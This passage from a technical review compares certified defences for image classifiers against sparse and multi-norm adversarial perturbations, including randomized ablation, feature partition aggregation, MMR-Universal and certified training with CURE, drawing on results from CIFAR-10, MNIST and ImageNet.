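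For a CIFAR-10 picture with 1,024 pixels and copies that each keep 25 of them, $\Delta$ is 22.0% if the attacker changes 10 pixels, so the correct class needs more than 72.0% of the votes. With 20 changed pixels, $\Delta$ is 39.3% and the class needs more than 89.3%. With 28 changed pixels, $\Delta$ exceeds one half, so even a unanimous vote can't guarantee the prediction.

The formula therefore sets a ceiling on the budget that can be certified, however good the network is. The last column of the table gives this ceiling, calculated from the formula. The other figures are Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10. The median certificate is the largest budget at which certified accuracy is at least 50%.

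| Pixels kept | Clean accuracy | Median certificate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.4% | 6 pixels | 27 pixels |
| 50 | 74.2% | 7 pixels | 13 pixels |
| 75 | 78.3% | 7 pixels | 9 pixels |
| 100 | 80.9% | 6 pixels | 6 pixels |
| 125 | 83.3% | 5 pixels | 5 pixels |
| 150 | 85.2% | 4 pixels | 4 pixels |

With 100 or more pixels kept, at least half of the pictures reach the ceiling, so a better network could not raise the median. With 25 kept, the network limits the median, because 25 pixels show too little of each picture for one class to win by a large enough margin. Certifying a picture against changes to 20 pixels is possible only if the copies keep at most 34 pixels, or 3.3% of the picture. An undefended network of the same type has a clean accuracy of 93.0%.

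The network also overfits, which surprised Levine and Feizi because training probably never uses the same selection of pixels twice. With 75 pixels kept, the network classified 99.3% of the training copies correctly but only 74.1% of the test copies. Better generalization would raise the certificates that are below the ceiling.

There are too many possible copies to classify them all, so the method classifies a random sample of 10,000 and calculates a lower confidence limit on the correct class's share of the votes. Levine and Feizi accept a 5% chance of error for each certificate. On MNIST and ImageNet, the median certificates did not change when they used a larger sample and allowed only a 0.1% chance of error.

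Blanking the dropped pixels gives stronger guarantees because it shows the network which pixels are missing. Lee and colleagues had proposed a similar scheme that replaces the dropped pixels with random values, without marking which ones are real. Its median certificate on MNIST was 4 pixels, compared with 8 for blanking. On ImageNet it covered a single colour channel of one pixel, compared with 16 whole pixels for blanking.

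The ImageNet result used copies that each kept 1,000 of an image's 50,176 pixels, and clean accuracy was 61.0%. Among images with a certificate, the median certificate covered changes to 33 pixels, and the maximum possible with 1,000 pixels kept was 34. To certify 200 pixels, the budget used to test sAT and sTRADES on ImageNet-100, each copy could keep only about 170 pixels.

### Better estimates and fixed groups of pixels

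*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) improved these certificates in two ways. One was to round the estimated limits on each class's share of the votes to the nearest possible values, since each share must be a whole number of copies divided by the total. The paper reports that this rounding makes a negligible difference when only the top answer counts.

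The other change helps much more. Levine and Feizi's experiments treated all the votes that the correct class might not have as if they belonged to one rival. Jia and colleagues estimate a limit for every class separately and require only that the lead over the strongest rival exceed $2\Delta$. Suppose the correct class has 50% of the votes and the strongest rival has 15%. The older condition certifies nothing, because the correct class has no majority. The newer one works as long as $\Delta$ is below 17.5%, which allows 19 changed pixels if each copy keeps 10. (This leaves out the small allowance for sampling error.)

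On 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, with 50 pixels kept, the better estimates raised certified accuracy from 70.4% to 74.6% for one changed pixel and from 61.0% to 63.6% for five. Jia and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger budget from the same vote shares without assumptions about the network. Further progress therefore requires a better network, knowledge of how it works, or a different way of dividing up the picture.

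*Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) presents feature partition aggregation, which splits an image's pixels into $T$ fixed groups that don't overlap, trains a small network on each, and has the networks vote on the label. Every pixel belongs to one group, so changing it can affect only one vote. With 115 networks, each network gets about nine pixels, spread regularly across the image. If "truck" has 71 votes and the runner-up has 20, an attacker who changes 25 pixels can move at most 25 votes, so "truck" still wins by 46 to 45 in the worst case.

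In that example, the 24 votes for other classes do not increase the certificate. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore also try a run-off, in which every network votes again, this time between the top two classes. The run-off raised the median certificate on CIFAR-10 from 11 pixels to 13, compared with 10 for Jia and colleagues' version of ablation.

A certificate for the partitioned classifier holds with certainty because it involves no random sampling. Computing it takes 7 milliseconds, compared with more than five seconds for a certificate from 100,000 ablated copies. It also remains valid if the attacker has changed the same pixels in all the training pictures. On a single machine, training takes about ten times as long as for ablation, although the 115 networks can train in parallel.

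The next table gives the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for each budget and method, among the settings that Hammoudeh and Lowd tabulated.

| Method | 13 pixels | 26 pixels | 39 pixels | 52 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, Levine and Feizi | 38.8% | 27.5% | 18.6% | 14.0% |
| Ablation, Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 35.8% | 27.1% | 21.2% |
| Partition with run-off | 50.0% | 38.4% | 31.7% | 27.6% |

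The partition's lead over the better version of ablation grows from 2.5 points to 6.4. But settings that certify more pixels have lower clean accuracy. The partitioned classifier's clean accuracy is 62.4% in the setting that is best at 13 pixels and 44.6% in the one that is best at 52.

### Certified against measured robustness

Levine and Feizi ran a black-box attack on their own MNIST classifier to compare its certified and measured robustness. The median certificate was 8 pixels, while the attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed on a sample of 275 images. The true median robustness lies somewhere between the two. On an undefended network, the same attack had to change a median of 9 pixels.

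The gap between measured and certified robustness is also large outside image classification. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies classifiers of network traffic against l2 perturbations and reports measured robustness 16 to 32 percentage points above certified accuracy. The attacks were transferred from other models, so a direct attack might have narrowed the gap.

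For CIFAR-10, we can compare the partitioned classifier's certificates with the measured accuracy of sAT and sTRADES under sAA. The certified column is for a single ensemble of 115 networks with ordinary voting, while Zhong and Liu trained separate sAT and sTRADES networks for each budget.

| Budget | Certified, partition | Measured, sAT | Measured, sTRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean pictures) | 62.4% | 80.9–86.4% | 89.8–90.3% |
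| 10 pixels | 51.2% | 57.4% | 71.6% |
| 15 pixels (certified for 13) | 47.7% | 37.6% | 63.7% |
| 20 pixels | 40.0% | 36.2% | 61.7%, or 46.7% under patches |

At 20 pixels, the partitioned classifier is provably more robust than the sAT network on these test pictures. No attack within that budget can bring its accuracy below 40.0%, while a known attack brings sAT's down to 36.2%. The same is true at 15 pixels, because the 40.0% guarantee also holds for any smaller budget.

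Either sTRADES or the partitioned classifier could be more accurate at a budget of 20 pixels, since the true accuracy of sTRADES is at most 46.7% and that of the partitioned classifier is at least 40.0%. An ensemble of 180 networks with a run-off narrows the range a little, since it certifies 41.6% even at 24 pixels.

Even if the partitioned classifier is more robust, its low clean accuracy makes it a poor choice in most settings. Suppose the sTRADES network's true accuracy at 20 pixels were only 30%, and the partitioned classifier's were 40%. The partitioned classifier would then be 10 points more accurate on attacked pictures but 27.4 points less accurate on clean ones, so it would make fewer mistakes overall only if more than 73% of the pictures had been attacked.

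Certified defences do better against patches, because a patch of known shape can go in only a few hundred places. Levine and Feizi's derandomized smoothing, a version of ablation for patches, can therefore classify every ablated copy of a picture instead of a sample. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's comparison on CIFAR-10, it certifies 57.7% of pictures against a 5 × 5 patch, and Metzen and Yatsura's BagCert certifies 60.0%. Zhong and Liu measured 55.9% for a network adversarially trained on patches of that size, so the certified defences are provably more robust to this attack. However, their guarantees depend on the patch's shape. Against rectangles of 24 pixels, derandomized smoothing certifies from 0% to 72.7% of pictures, depending on the rectangle's proportions, and BagCert from 43.1% to 60.2%. The partitioned classifier's 41.6% at 24 pixels holds for any shape and any number of patches.

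### Guarantees in several norms

Certificates against l1, l2 and l-infinity perturbations usually come from adding random noise to every pixel instead of removing pixels, and the type of noise must suit the norm. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists Gaussian noise for l2 and Laplace noise for l1. For l-infinity, it cites work that achieved state-of-the-art results by converting l2 guarantees.

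A single l2 certificate could in principle cover all the usual CIFAR-10 budgets if its radius were large enough. Covering the l-infinity budget requires a radius of 1.74, and covering 20 pixels requires 7.7. The l1 budget of 12 requires 3.46, the square root of 12, because no value can change by more than 1, so the squared changes sum to at most 12.

Jia and colleagues converted the l2 certificates from Gaussian noise into pixel counts. Covering any change to one colour pixel takes an l2 radius of 1.73, almost the same as covering the usual l-infinity budget. Covering four pixels takes 3.46, the same as covering the l1 budget. With the best of five noise levels, the method certified 11.8% of CIFAR-10 images for one pixel and none for four. It would therefore guarantee about 12% accuracy at the l-infinity budget and none against the union of the l-infinity and l1 budgets. Ablation, which is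 built for sparse changes, certified 64.6% for four pixels even with the older estimates.

MMR-Universal, the training penalty by Croce and Hein, aims at l1 and l-infinity guarantees together. A ReLU network is linear within each polytope of the input space, so the distance from a picture to a flat boundary $w \cdot x + b = 0$ has a simple formula:

$$d_1 = \frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\max_i |w_i|}, \qquad d_\infty = \frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\sum_i |w_i|}.$$

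For each training picture, the penalty takes the closest boundaries of its polytope and the boundaries between its own class and the others, and adds for each one

$$\lambda_1 \max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_1}{\gamma_1}\Big) + \lambda_\infty \max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_\infty}{\gamma_\infty}\Big).$$

$\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_\infty$ are the target distances, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_\infty$ are weights. With a target of 2 in l1, a boundary at a distance of 1.5 adds $0.25\lambda_1$ to the penalty, and one beyond 2 adds nothing. The penalty thus enlarges the linear region around each picture in both norms, and the convex-hull theorem gives the guarantees for the norms in between.

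Suppose every boundary is at least 2 away in l1 and 0.01 away in l-infinity. The theorem then guarantees robustness to l2 perturbations up to 0.14. If we didn't know that the network is linear there, its resistance to the two attacks would guarantee only 0.037. Both figures are well below the usual l2 budget of 0.5.

Croce and Hein report that earlier training schemes, including their own penalty for a single norm, gave provable robustness to only one kind of perturbation. Their MMR-Universal method produced the first networks with non-trivial guarantees for l1, l2 and l-infinity perturbations at once, on four datasets. At the budgets they used, l1 attacks on a normally trained network found no adversarial examples within the l-infinity set, and l-infinity attacks found none within the l1 set. A guarantee for one set therefore does not rule out successful attacks in the other.

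Certified training often uses interval bound propagation, which calculates limits on each unit's output when the input varies within the budget. If a unit computes $2a - b$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives limits on the final scores, and training adjusts the network until the correct class has the highest score even in the worst case. The limits are valid but often loose, because the calculation treats $a$ and $b$ as independent even if they can't both take their worst values at the same time.

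CURE, from *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024), extends certified training to several norms. Its three losses, CURE-Joint, CURE-Max and CURE-Random, parallel the avg, max and random strategies of joint adversarial training. CURE also aligns the bounds for different norms, mixes in ordinary training, and can fine-tune a network that already has certified training. On MNIST, its union robustness was as much as 32.0% higher than that of an earlier certified training method by Müller and colleagues. The gain reached 25.8% for CIFAR-10 and 10.6% for TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10, CURE also raised robustness to two kinds of perturbation not used in training, by up to 6.8% for geometric changes and 16% for patches.

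These are the largest gains, not typical ones. The baseline was probably easy to beat on the union, since certified training usually considers only l-infinity. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which combines interval bounds with an adversarially trained teacher network, still considers only l-infinity and calls this standard.

### Whether certificates show a trade-off between norms

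Certificates show a clear trade-off between clean accuracy and the size of the budget. They are much weaker evidence of a trade-off between sparse and dense robustness, because a classifier can lack a guarantee without being vulnerable. With ablation, for example, if an attacker changes every pixel by 1/255, every copy contains changed pixels and $\Delta$ is 1. The certificate therefore covers no dense attack, however faint, although a change that small might not alter the outcome of the vote. The partitioned classifier's guarantee has the same gap, because a dense attack could in principle change all 115 votes at once.

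When certified training covers only one norm, the lack of a guarantee for other norms is also ambiguous, because the network may be vulnerable to those attacks or may resist them without anyone being able to prove it. In the attack-based tests, networks trained only on l-infinity perturbations still classified more than half of their images correctly under the usual l2 attack, although nothing in their training guaranteed it.

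The conflict described for linear classifiers also appears in the distance formulas behind MMR-Universal, since $d_1$ depends on the largest weight and $d_\infty$ on the sum of all the weights. Measuring how much robustness is lost to this conflict would require networks of the same design with certified training for l1 alone, for l-infinity alone, and for both, all certified at the same budgets. A simpler test of the trade-off between sparse and dense robustness would be to run a standard l-infinity attack on the partitioned classifier, with the attack adapted to target all the voting networks at once.
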